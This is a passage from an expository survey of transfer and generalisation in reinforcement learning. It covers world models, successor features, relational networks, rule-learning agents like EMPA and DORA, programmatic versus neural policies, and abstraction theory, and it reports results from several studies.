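The model didn't help in the last row, which matters most for zero-shot transfer. The agents imagined experience only from recorded states, so they never practised in a two-wall maze, and at test time they used the value function without planning. Young and colleagues note that planning during the test would have helped. They also found that the model predicted the agent's position almost perfectly throughout the two-wall mazes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can help an agent learn more from a little data from a new task, but not that the agent can do without such data.

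### Random mazes, buttons and pipes

The same researchers then let agents collect their own data in three larger environments with simple rules and complicated solutions.

- In ProcMaze, every episode takes place in a new random maze.
- In ButtonGrid, the agent walks around a 5×5 grid and has to switch on all the buttons. Stepping on a button again switches it off.
- In PanFlute, each action sends a signal up one of several pipes of different lengths. The agent earns a reward only when signals reach the ends of all the pipes at once. With nine pipes, the chance that nine random actions achieve this is about one in 387 million.

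Agents with and without a model made the same number of updates, and each update used 320 real or imagined transitions. In ProcMaze and ButtonGrid, agents with a simple learned model clearly outperformed DQN without one once the tasks were complicated enough. Their lead grew when all the agents had a tenth as much experience and trained ten times as much on each step. But in the easiest versions of ButtonGrid, the simple model did worse when data was plentiful, perhaps because fewer buttons provide fewer examples of what a button does.

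On some of the harder PanFlute tasks, agents did better with learned models than with a perfect one. The true reward is zero unless every pipe is active at its end. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward when most of the pipes were active, so the agent could learn from partial progress. To test this explanation, the researchers froze models at different stages of training and trained a new agent with each. Partly trained models led to good performance fastest. So an agent with a model may do well for reasons other than accurate prediction.

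The environments also favoured models, because they occasionally moved the agent into a rewarding state at random. This let it learn what earned a reward before it could get there itself. Removing these random moves generally hurt the agents with models, and in PanFlute with plentiful data, DQN without a model then did better. In an open grid where the network had to memorise each transition separately, the model fell further behind as the grid grew. This fits the theorem, because there was no structure to exploit.

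### Unseen levels and unseen tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, ran a controlled comparison on games with test levels. They used MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans by tree search with a learned model. Unlike the one-step models described so far, MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and actions from an internal summary of the state, and that summary need not describe the next screen. They also built a Q-learning agent with the same network and the same way of replaying experience, but no model. They trained all the agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game for 30 million frames. The scores below are for new levels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

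| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs images | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to recognise which frames follow the present one | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own later internal features | 0.64 |

Most of MuZero's lead over Q-learning, 0.09 out of 0.14, appears before the agent does any planning. Learning the model improves the network's features, and those features help on new levels whatever the agent does with the predictions. Making the model predict more than rewards, values and actions added another 0.14. The extra predictions helped even among agents with equal training scores, so the benefit wasn't just faster learning, but they made almost no difference with only 10 training levels.

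The results were much weaker when the task itself changed. In MetaWorld, the set of simulated manipulation tasks, the researchers trained agents from images on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on others without further training.

| Agent and training set | Success on training tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10 tasks | 85.2% | 6.8% |
| MuZero, 10 tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% |
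| Q-learning, 45 tasks | 55.9% | 10.8% |
| MuZero, 45 tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on unseen tasks but still failed at most of them, and reconstructing images made little difference (25.0% and 18.5%). Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model's data came from attempts at the training tasks, so it may be inaccurate elsewhere. Its features may suit only the rewards it has learned to predict. An agent that knows how objects move also still has to find out what the new task rewards, as in the corridor with the moved reward.

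A robot that receives its task in words avoids some of this difficulty. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, which generates a video of what should happen next along with the movements to bring it about. On ten tasks absent from its training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it made 39.5% progress on average. Pretrained policies that turn images and instructions directly into movements made 16.3% progress, although their training may have included some of the tasks. On a second robot, DreamZero completed 22.5% of unseen tasks, compared with 12.5% and 7.5% for two other policies. These are large gains on new tasks, but the systems differ in their networks and pretraining as well as in whether they predict video, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with MuZero.

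### Between a value and a model

An agent can also separate what it wants from what will happen without learning a one-step model. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for tasks with different rewards but the same dynamics. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as whether the agent has picked up food or water, and write the reward as a weighted sum:

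r = φ · w

The weights w say how much each feature is worth in the present task. The agent learns the successor features ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose that going left under one old policy yields 3 units of food and no water, and going right under another yields 1 unit of food and 2 of water. If a unit of each is worth 1, both directions are worth 3. If the agent becomes thirsty and a unit of water is now worth 2, going right is worth 5 and going left is still worth 3. To prefer going right, the agent only has to learn the new weights.

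In each state, the agent considers all its old policies and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the result is at least as good as the best of the old policies, apart from errors in the estimates. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new task:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1−γ) × (largest size of φ × distance from w to the nearest solved task's weights + estimation error)

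For γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 20, so the guarantee is useful only when an old task was very similar to the new one. In practice, the method also did well when the old tasks were less similar. In a four-room world with good and bad objects whose values changed 250 times, its average return was more than twice that of a method that reused old policies in a simpler way.

Successor features still depend on the agent's old policies. In the corridor with the moved reward, an agent whose only old policy was to walk right would find the reward at the left end only from the cell next to it, because its predictions assume that after one step left it will walk right again. An agent with a one-step model could plan the whole route. A new wall would be worse, since it could make the stored totals wrong for every old policy that passed that way. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning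 Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards that aren't an exact weighted sum of the features, but successor features are still a remedy only for changes in reward.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, replace the reward with several measurements that a player would see on the screen. In the shooting game Doom, these are ammunition, health and the number of monsters killed. For each action, a network predicts how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A goal vector weights the measurements. *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019) gives the example of weights of 0.5 for ammunition, 1 for health and −1 for kills, which lead the agent to collect supplies and avoid fighting. As in Monte Carlo learning, the network is trained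 on what actually happened rather than on its own estimates.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with fixed goal weights and another with goal weights chosen at random between 0 and 1 in each episode. When both were tested with health as the only goal, the first ended with an average health of 2.7 and the second with 77.8. The second agent did almost as well as the first on the original goal, with 31.5 kills against 33.6. So transfer required training with varied goals as well as separating goals from predictions.

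Agents also did better when they predicted more things. In mazes with varied textures, an agent that predicted all three measurements at all six delays made 22.6 kills. An agent that predicted only kills made 10.3, and one that predicted only kills at a single delay made 5.0. This result and MuZero's both suggest that much of the benefit of prediction comes from a richer training signal, which doesn't have to be about the next step.

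### Errors that grow with the plan

A one-step model's mistakes accumulate over a plan because the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model. Longer predictions like those above partly avoid this. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most ε and that the model multiplies any existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that grows in the same way. With ε = 0.01, H = 50 and L = 1.1, the sum is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1.

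Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) found this difference in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, where they trained networks on simple simulated systems and varied how quickly each system recovered from a disturbance. Prediction error soon levelled off in stable systems but grew rapidly in systems close to instability. The system's dynamics mattered more than the model's design or training. Long plans may therefore be reliable for a robot arm that settles after each movement but not for a pole that tips over.

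Planning can also hurt performance by favoring plans whose value the model overestimates. If a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, using a model whose estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 3.2. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is to choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong. On a changed task, where the agent most needs to plan, the model is probably less accurate, so this danger is greater.

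Shorter plans, ensembles of models and predictions in a learned internal space all help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no available method eliminates the problem. For example, *SkyJEPA* (2026) predicts a drone's flight in an internal space and converts the result into physical quantities such as position. It is designed to keep long predictions stable enough for a controller to move from simulation to a real drone without further training.

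### Accurate models that control badly

A model can predict well and still be of little use. Irpan and Song point out that a network trained to predict video frames may use its capacity to model textures and backgrounds. These details can even speed up learning on the training levels, because the agent can use them to tell where it is, but then mislead it on new levels.

The Procgen results partly support this worry. Reconstructing images helped MuZero, but only about half as much as predicting internal features did. *VIGOR* (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing agents with visual distractions that were absent from training. One of them was DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on experience the model generates. Training DreamerV3's internal representation to be more consistent raised its average score from 635 to 768 on a set of simulated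 control tasks, and its score from 64 to 98 on a set of robot manipulation tasks. A standard world model evidently loses a good deal of performance to changes in appearance that don't affect the task.

Even without images, a better prediction score may not mean better control. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. They compared each model's likelihood, the probability it gave to what actually happened, with the reward a planner earned using that model. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data from the full range of states, there was no clear relationship.

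They also adjusted the last layer of a good cart model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner fail without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A few small errors were enough, because a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong where the planner's decisions depend on it.

Some mismatch is harmless on a single task, where the agent can ignore states it never visits, but a changed task may lead it to those states. Models trained only on the planner's own runs soon became inaccurate elsewhere, even as they improved on those runs.

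### When the dynamics change

The case for one-step models is strongest when the rules stay the same and only the layout or the reward changes. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the rules change. In CartPole, they varied the pole's length and the force of each push on the cart. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, they varied properties such as the mass of its body. The "moderate" tests used values outside the training range, and the "extreme" tests used values even further outside it. The table shows average returns for a planner with several one-step models and for PPO.

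| Agent | CartPole: training | Moderate | Extreme | HalfCheetah: training | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 194 | 171 | 143 | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| Planner with context | 196 | 187 | 149 | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |
| PPO | 200 | 199 | 188 | 2,043 | 808 | 574 |
| PPO with context | 200 | 198 | 193 | 2,652 | 1,224 | 1,021 |

In CartPole, PPO kept 94% of its return under extreme changes, while the planner kept 74%, even though it had the true reward function. As with the slippery floor in the corridor, the old policy still roughly works, because pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans suits poles of many lengths. Neither approach transferred well in HalfCheetah. Under moderate changes, the planner kept 46% of its return and PPO kept 40%.

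Lee and colleagues' remedy is to infer the context from the last few transitions. One network turns them into a short list of numbers z, and the one-step model predicts the next state from the present state, the action and z. The network is also trained so that z helps a second model predict the previous state from the next one. This makes z less likely to capture only what helps with forward prediction in the training tasks. Simply adding the past transitions to the model's input worked less well and sometimes did harm.

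With the inferred context, the planner kept 86% of its return in HalfCheetah under moderate changes and 56% under extreme ones. Giving PPO the same context also improved its scores in that task, but by less. The planner gained much less in some other tasks, including a simulated humanoid.

A model's state description can matter as much as whether the model adapts. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two kinds of world model in one room of a four-room grid and tested their predictions in the other rooms without further training. The errors depended strongly on the state description. When the model received the agent's position and direction, it predicted less accurately in the new rooms, especially at positions far outside the training range. Moving forward has the same effect in any room, but a network that has seen only some coordinates may not learn this. *DreamSAC* (2026) instead builds physical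 structure into the model using Hamiltonian equations, which relate a system's motion to its energy. It outperformed DreamerV3 with unseen goals and camera views, and its largest gains came when the physical properties of the simulated bodies changed.

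## Do objects, relations and programs explain the better transfer?

Systems built around objects, rules or program code often transfer better than ordinary networks, but they usually differ from those networks in other ways too. Objects alone don't seem to be enough, since A3C still did badly on most Breakout variations even when it was given entities as input, and the object-centric agents in the altered Atari games handled new colours but not most gameplay changes. The benefit might instead come from the relations between objects, the rules they follow, or the form of the policy. If so, a network with the same information and equally careful training should still transfer less well.

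### Networks that compare pairs of objects

Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept an ordinary model-free policy and added a module that compares every part of the image with every other part. A few image-processing layers first turn the screen into a grid of cells, each with a list of features and its coordinates. The module treats each cell as an entity, whether or not it contains an object. For each entity i it computes three lists of d numbers: a query qᵢ, a label kᵢ and a content vᵢ. The entity then receives a weighted average of all the contents:

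aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

This operation is called self-attention. Suppose a room contains a red key and three locks. If the key's query matches the red lock's label with a score of 3 and the other two labels with a score of 0, the red lock gets 91% of the weight. The same formula applies to every pair of entities, regardless of the distance between them or the total number of entities. Applying the module several times lets the network follow a chain from a key to a lock to the next key.

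The test took place in Box-World, a room of 12 by 12 cells. The agent picks up a loose key, opens the box whose lock has the same colour, takes the key inside and continues until it reaches a gem. Each key works only once, and some boxes lead to dead ends. In training, the agent had to open at most four boxes. The comparison agent replaced the relational module with extra convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring cells.

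| Levels | Relational module | Convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training: up to 4 boxes | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock never needed together in training | 97% | 13% |

Both agents saw the same images and used the same learning algorithm, and neither was told what the objects were, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one between A3C and the Schema Network. It is still imperfect, because the comparison agent had not mastered the training levels either. The last test is also easier than it sounds, because the "new" pairs of keys and locks had appeared in training, though only on dead-end branches, and a key always has the colour of its lock.

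The module's advantage depends on the task. In seven small StarCraft II tasks, with no change of task between training and testing, the relational agent scored higher than the convolutional one in five, tied in one and scored lower in one. Most of the differences were small, such as 303 against 295 in a battle task. Box-World, by contrast, depends entirely on matching objects that may be far apart.

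### Learning the rules of a game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent that works out the rules of each game it plays. The agent, EMPA, receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and the events between them. It describes a game with three kinds of statement:

- how each class of object moves, for example at random or towards the player
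- what happens when objects of two classes touch, for example that one pushes or destroys the other
- which class of object has to disappear for the player to win or lose

With ten classes of object, this language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the description that best explains what it has seen. It assumes that a given kind of contact always has the same effect, so it can often learn a rule from a single collision. To learn quickly, it plans routes solely to cause kinds of contact it hasn't yet observed. It then searches for a winning plan by simulating the game under the most probable rules.

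The test covered 90 games with four to six levels each. The levels of a game share their rules but have different layouts, so rules learned on one level carry over to the next. For comparison, 300 people played the games, with 20 people on each. Plain coloured blocks replaced the usual pictures, so people couldn't recognise a key or a monster by its looks. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

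(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

An agent that wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the score of one that has won two levels after 250,000 steps.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs in about two thirds. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. Much of this gap concerns learning speed, but Double DQN also failed to transfer what it had learned in one game, Butterflies, where the player has to catch butterflies before they touch every cocoon. It won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, then failed to win the fifth within a million because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently. EMPA won all five within 1,000 steps.

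Weakened versions of EMPA provide the most useful evidence about structure. Replacing its planned exploration with random actions, or removing the heuristics that guide its planner, made it fail in many games about as often as double DQN. These versions still had the objects and the language for rules, so a good representation wasn't enough without a way to gather the right experience and use it.

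### From Breakout to Pong

A person who can play Breakout or Pong soon understands the other, even though the paddle moves sideways in Breakout and up and down in Pong. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, reproduced this transfer with DORA, a model of human analogy. They argue that transfer between such different tasks requires representing relations explicitly, and cite an earlier relational network built to answer questions about images. Its accuracy at judging whether two objects were the same fell to chance when the test combined familiar shapes and colours in new ways.

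DORA starts with a program that finds enclosed outlines and records each object's position, size and colour. It learns relations by comparing objects:

1. Two objects become active together and inhibit each other. The one with the larger value on some dimension, such as horizontal position, becomes active first. DORA attaches "more" to that object and "less" to the other.
2. It compares several such cases. The features they share receive about twice as much input as the rest, so a new unit can learn to respond to "more horizontal position" whatever the objects are.
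3. It links "more horizontal position" for one object with "less horizontal position" for another, which gives the relation "right of".

A relation is useful only if the agent knows which object fills which role. DORA encodes these pairings through timing (Doumas, Puebla and Martin, 2018, *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*). The unit for a role fires just before the unit for the object that fills it. The same units can therefore represent both "the ball is right of the paddle" and "the paddle is right of the ball" by firing in a different order.

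DORA learned its relations from 250 games of random play in Breakout, then spent 1,000 games learning which action suits which relation. One rule it learned was "if the ball is right of the paddle, move right". To play Pong, it matched "the paddle ends up further right" with "the paddle ends up higher", and inferred that it should move up when the ball is above the paddle. It played well in its first game, without further training. Four neural networks, three of which used DORA's program for finding objects, scored zero in Pong after learning Breakout.

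In a further experiment, DORA learned relations from 300 pictures of assorted objects and then needed only 800 games to learn Breakout. In another, disrupting the timing after DORA had learned Breakout prevented it from transferring to Pong. This confirms that DORA relies on keeping track of roles, but it doesn't show that other systems must do so in the same way.

The networks used the same vision program as DORA but lacked two of its advantages. DORA had learned many relations, including colour and size, but the researchers chose which ones it used to play. In Breakout these were the ball's horizontal position relative to the paddle and relative to where the ball had just been. Each comparison has three outcomes (left, right or level), so DORA had to learn what to do in only nine situations. The networks received the full list of positions, sizes and colours. DORA also had a description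 of what each action in Pong does to the paddle, while a standard network has only a separate output for each button. Without that description, no network could have known which button moves the paddle up.

### How much is built in

The usual objection to these systems is that their designers supply the knowledge that makes transfer possible. EMPA is the clearest case, because its designers wrote its hypotheses in a restricted form of the language that defines the games. The true rules were therefore nearly always among the candidates, a condition under which a Bayesian agent does well. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match the agent's hypotheses less closely.

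Such systems may also scale badly. DORA stores a separate value for each combination of relations and action. Its two comparisons, each with three possible results, give nine situations, and ten comparisons would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Doumas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet fully solved the problem of choosing the relevant relations from a large set.

Defenders reply that learning can replace the hand-coded parts. Zambaldi and colleagues supplied no objects or relations, only a network suited to comparing things. In *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, Puebla and Doumas (2022) worked on learning the rules themselves from reward in versions of Breakout, Pong and Demon Attack. Language models can now write rules for Atari games, as in PoE-World. Tsividis and colleagues hope other researchers will explore how deep learning, meta-learning or simulated evolution might supply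 assumptions like those built into EMPA, but they leave open how far machines can acquire such knowledge from experience alone.

Ordinary networks can also learn relations that transfer, if their training requires it. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (2019) trained networks to apply a relation from one domain in another, then tested them on new pairings of domains. Networks reached 83% accuracy on the hardest questions when the wrong answer choices in training had been plausible, and 58% when they had been random. A network can often rule out random choices without working out the relation, so training with them does less to make it learn the relation.

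These replies are convincing about each part separately, but they don't show that one system can find its own objects, relations and rules from images and then transfer as well as the hand-built systems. They do suggest that better training can provide some of the benefits of structure. The most direct test of this idea concerns programs.

### Policies written as programs

A programmatic policy is a short program in a language designed for the task. It can be expected to transfer well because it usually reads only a few variables, which gives it fewer chances to pick up a shortcut, and because a loop works as well on a large grid as on a small one. Programs are also easier to read and check than networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three benchmarks on which programs had appeared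 to transfer much better than networks.

The first is TORCS, a car-racing simulator. A method called NDPS trains a neural network to drive, then searches for a program that imitates it and earns a high return. The programs consist of simple controllers joined by if-then rules. Each controller compares a sensor reading with a target and computes

command = c₁ × (present error) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (latest change in the reading)

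where the error is the target minus the reading.

The second is Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Its programs use loops and conditions such as "the cell in front is clear". A method called LEAPS trains a network to represent programs as lists of numbers, so that programs that behave similarly have similar lists, and then searches among those lists.

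In the third, Parking, a car has to get out of a space between two other cars. The policy is a finite-state machine, which means it has a few modes, each with a fixed action. In one mode, for example, the car moves forward and left until it gets too close to the car in front. The policy then switches to a mode that moves the car back and right.

### Racing more slowly

On the racing tracks, Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that programs transferred because they drove slowly. The reward at each moment was

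β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. For a car that points straight along the track, this comes to V(β − |d|). With the original β of 1, going faster pays whenever |d| is less than 1. The researchers reduced β to 0.5, so that speed pays only within half that distance. They left the rest of the reward alone and trained networks with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

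The table gives lap times, or the average distance at which the cars crashed. Each percentage is the share of trained networks that completed the new track.

| Track | Programs (NDPS) | Networks, β = 1 | Networks, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash at 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash at 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
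| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash at 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash at 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

The networks in the middle column drove fastest in training but crashed on every new track. With the more cautious reward, most networks that had learned the training track could also drive the new ones. Those trained on Aalborg were faster than the programs on both of their test tracks.

The percentages leave out networks that never learned the training track. Only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the "100%" is based on four networks. Anyone choosing a network could discard the failures before the test, so leaving them out is fair when measuring transfer. But the failures do show that training was unreliable, whereas all three programs in the original study completed their test tracks.

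The result also fits the argument of Ghosh and colleagues that the best policy for the training tasks may be a poor choice under uncertainty. Driving at full speed is best on a track the agent knows, and a hand-designed cautious reward compensates for the agent not knowing the bends on other tracks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) reports that networks can also transfer reliably to unseen vehicles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

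### Seeing less of the grid

In the original Karel comparison, the programs could test only the cells next to the robot and whether there was a marker, while one kind of network saw the whole grid. Another kind had the same view as the programs, plus a recurrent memory (an LSTM), but often failed to learn even on the small grids.

Rajabpour and colleagues used the narrow view with a small network that had no memory, and added the robot's last action to its input. On a staircase, for example, the surroundings can look the same on the way up and down, and the last action helps tell the two apart. They trained the agents with PPO on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested them on grids of 100 by 100. Each entry shows the average return on small grids and then on large ones, with a maximum of 1.

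| Task | Programs (LEAPS) | Network, whole grid | Network, narrow view and memory | Network, narrow view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
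| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The new network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two others. No method worked on large Harvester grids. In the maze, an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. An agent that sees the whole grid can just as well learn routes that work only in the mazes it trained on.

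The narrow view wasn't enough by itself, since the networks with recurrent memory had it too. The researchers also tuned their network's settings and, in three of the tasks, trained it from every combination of starting position and goal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning or more varied training.

### Leaving a tight parking space

The parking task gives the weakest support for the claim that networks can match programs. The two parked cars were 12 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11 to 12 units apart in the test. The researchers trained 15 networks using DQN and a new reward that encouraged the car to approach the exit, then compared them with 30 finite-state machines on 100 starting positions.

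| Measure | Programs, training | Programs, test | DQN, training | DQN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of positions solved | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |
| Share of policies that solved all 100 | 6% | 6% | 40% | 0% |

The programs and networks had about the same average success on the test, but the programs look more reliable. The two programs that solved every training position also solved every test position, while none of the six networks that solved every training position did so. Two successes are too few to settle whether programs are more reliable, though. If networks had the same chance of a perfect test score as programs, 2 in 30, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of 15 networks achieved one.

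A later version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), concludes that neural policies can match or exceed the out-of-distribution performance of programs on these benchmarks. The evidence supports this conclusion well for Karel and mostly for TORCS, but for Parking it holds on only one measure.

### Where programs should still win

According to the later version, for a type of policy to generalise, the set of possible policies must include one that works on the changed task (expressivity), and the training method must be able to find it (discoverability). Both programs and networks could express a good policy for the racing tracks and most of the Karel tasks. The original training didn't lead the networks to it, but narrower inputs and a cautious reward did.

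On this account, programs should have a real advantage where a solution needs something that networks struggle to learn, such as a data structure like a stack or a queue. The researchers made a version of the Karel maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works well and the agent has to remember where it has been. A network with recurrent memory, trained with PPO on 20-by-20 mazes, averaged 0.09 on those and 0.11 on 100-by-100 mazes. The researchers also used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves a program. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of cells to explore and searches outwards from the start until it reaches the goal. This program scored 1.00 at both sizes.

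This illustrates the idea well but is a poor test of it. The program had access to the full map of walls and the goal's position, while the network apparently received information only about nearby cells. Unequal inputs had also distorted the earlier comparisons. In addition, the language model's training data surely included breadth-first search, and the researchers ran FunSearch only once.

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) provides better evidence that length is a problem for networks. It studied language models that find shortest paths. The models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable, but neither it nor extra computation at test time removed this limit. A correct search program can handle paths of any length, given enough time and memory.

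### Smaller sets of abstract states

The small number of possible inputs explains the Karel result. The narrow view consists of four yes-or-no facts, and there are five possible last actions, which gives at most 2⁴ × 5 = 80 different inputs. An agent can meet all the important ones on a small grid, so a larger grid takes more steps but presents hardly any new inputs. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) develops a general theory of this effect.

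In this setting, the agent doesn't see the full state and has to act on its history of observations and actions. There are infinitely many possible histories, so the agent uses an abstraction φ, a function that assigns each history to one of a limited number of abstract states. It treats all histories in the same abstract state alike. The training and test tasks have the same rules but different starting states, and the test may begin much further from the goal.

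The theory's main novelty is that it lets the agent merge more states. Earlier definitions usually require all merged states to have nearly the same reward and chances of moving to each of the other abstract states. Mustakim and Lehnert require this only on average, with more weight on states that the agent visits often. They call the result a successor-weighted model reduction.

A corridor shows the difference between judging an abstraction by its worst error and by its average error. Suppose the agent starts N steps from a goal on its left, and the abstraction merges every position except the goal. Under a policy that always moves left, the merged model gives a 1/N chance of reaching the goal at each step. The true chance is 1 from the position next to the goal and 0 from the others. If the error at a position is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled transition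 probabilities, then for N = 100 it is 1.98 next to the goal and 0.02 elsewhere, with an average over the walk of about 0.04. A definition based on the worst error would rule out the merger, while one based on the average can allow it. The merged states have different values because their distances from the goal differ, but the best action in all of them is to move left.

The main theorem limits how much return the agent loses on the test task, compared with the best possible policy:

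loss ≤ 1/(1−γ) × Σ [ e_r + (γ/2)·V_max·e_p + o_r + (γ/2)·V_max·o_p ]

Here e_r and e_p are the errors in rewards and transitions that come from merging states, and o_r and o_p are the differences in rewards and transitions between the abstract versions of the training and test tasks. V_max is the highest possible value of a state. One part of the sum weights the errors by how often the best policy visits each state in the test, and the other weights them by how often the agent's own policy does.

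Like many such bounds, this one is useful only for short horizons. Suppose the highest reward is 1 and all four errors are 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2.2 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 202, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is only 100.

A second result shows how the number of abstract states, n, affects the loss after T steps of training. With k possible actions, the loss is at most of the order of

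1/nᵏ + (1 − u)·ε + u + B, where u = (n − 1)/(T + n − 1)

The first term is the error from merging, which shrinks as n grows. The quantity u is the share of the test that the agent is likely to spend in abstract states it never met in training, and it grows with n. After 1,000 steps, u is 0.7% for 8 abstract states and 91% for 10,000, so the best number of states is somewhere in between. The small number ε is the error in states the agent has met. B is the harm done when the same abstract state behaves differently in training and test, which the formula doesn't tie to n. The formula assumes that the agent's visits to abstract states in training and in the test are drawn at random from all possible patterns, which may not hold in real tasks.

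Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the theory with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent moves on an infinite grid and learns after each step only whether it has come closer to the goal. Its abstract state is the last few actions and observations. They worked out good actions for every such sequence that can arise from starts within three steps of the goal, then tested the agent from starts 50 steps away. Sequences of four steps worked much better than sequences of one or two, which contain too little information about the goal's direction. Sequences longer than four did worse because the agent acted at random on any sequence that had not occurred in training, and these became more common in the test as length increased.

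In their other experiment, the agent sees an arrow pointing towards the goal at the start, and nothing informative after that. An agent that used only three abstract states (the arrow pointed left, the arrow pointed right, goal reached) walked straight to the goal from any distance. An agent that used its full history soon dropped to chance as the distance grew, because it had never met such long histories in training. Even the three-state abstraction would fail if every arrow in training had pointed the same way.

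Both experiments use lookup tables, where an unfamiliar entry gives no information. A neural network can respond sensibly to an input that resembles a familiar one, so a large number of states may harm it less. Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that robust generalisation may require fewer abstract states instead of larger models, but larger networks generalised better in CoinRun and Procgen. The findings are compatible because a large network can still reduce its input to a few distinctions, but they mean that limiting a network's size is not a reliable way to get a small abstraction.

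The researchers also chose the abstractions themselves. Similarly, the designers of Karel's programs chose which cells a program could test, and DORA's designers chose its relations. Each choice removed details that an agent could have mistaken for the reason to act. A bad choice would remove something the changed task requires, such as the colour of the bricks when some of them lose the player points. Mustakim and Lehnert leave open how an agent could learn a suitable abstraction for itself.
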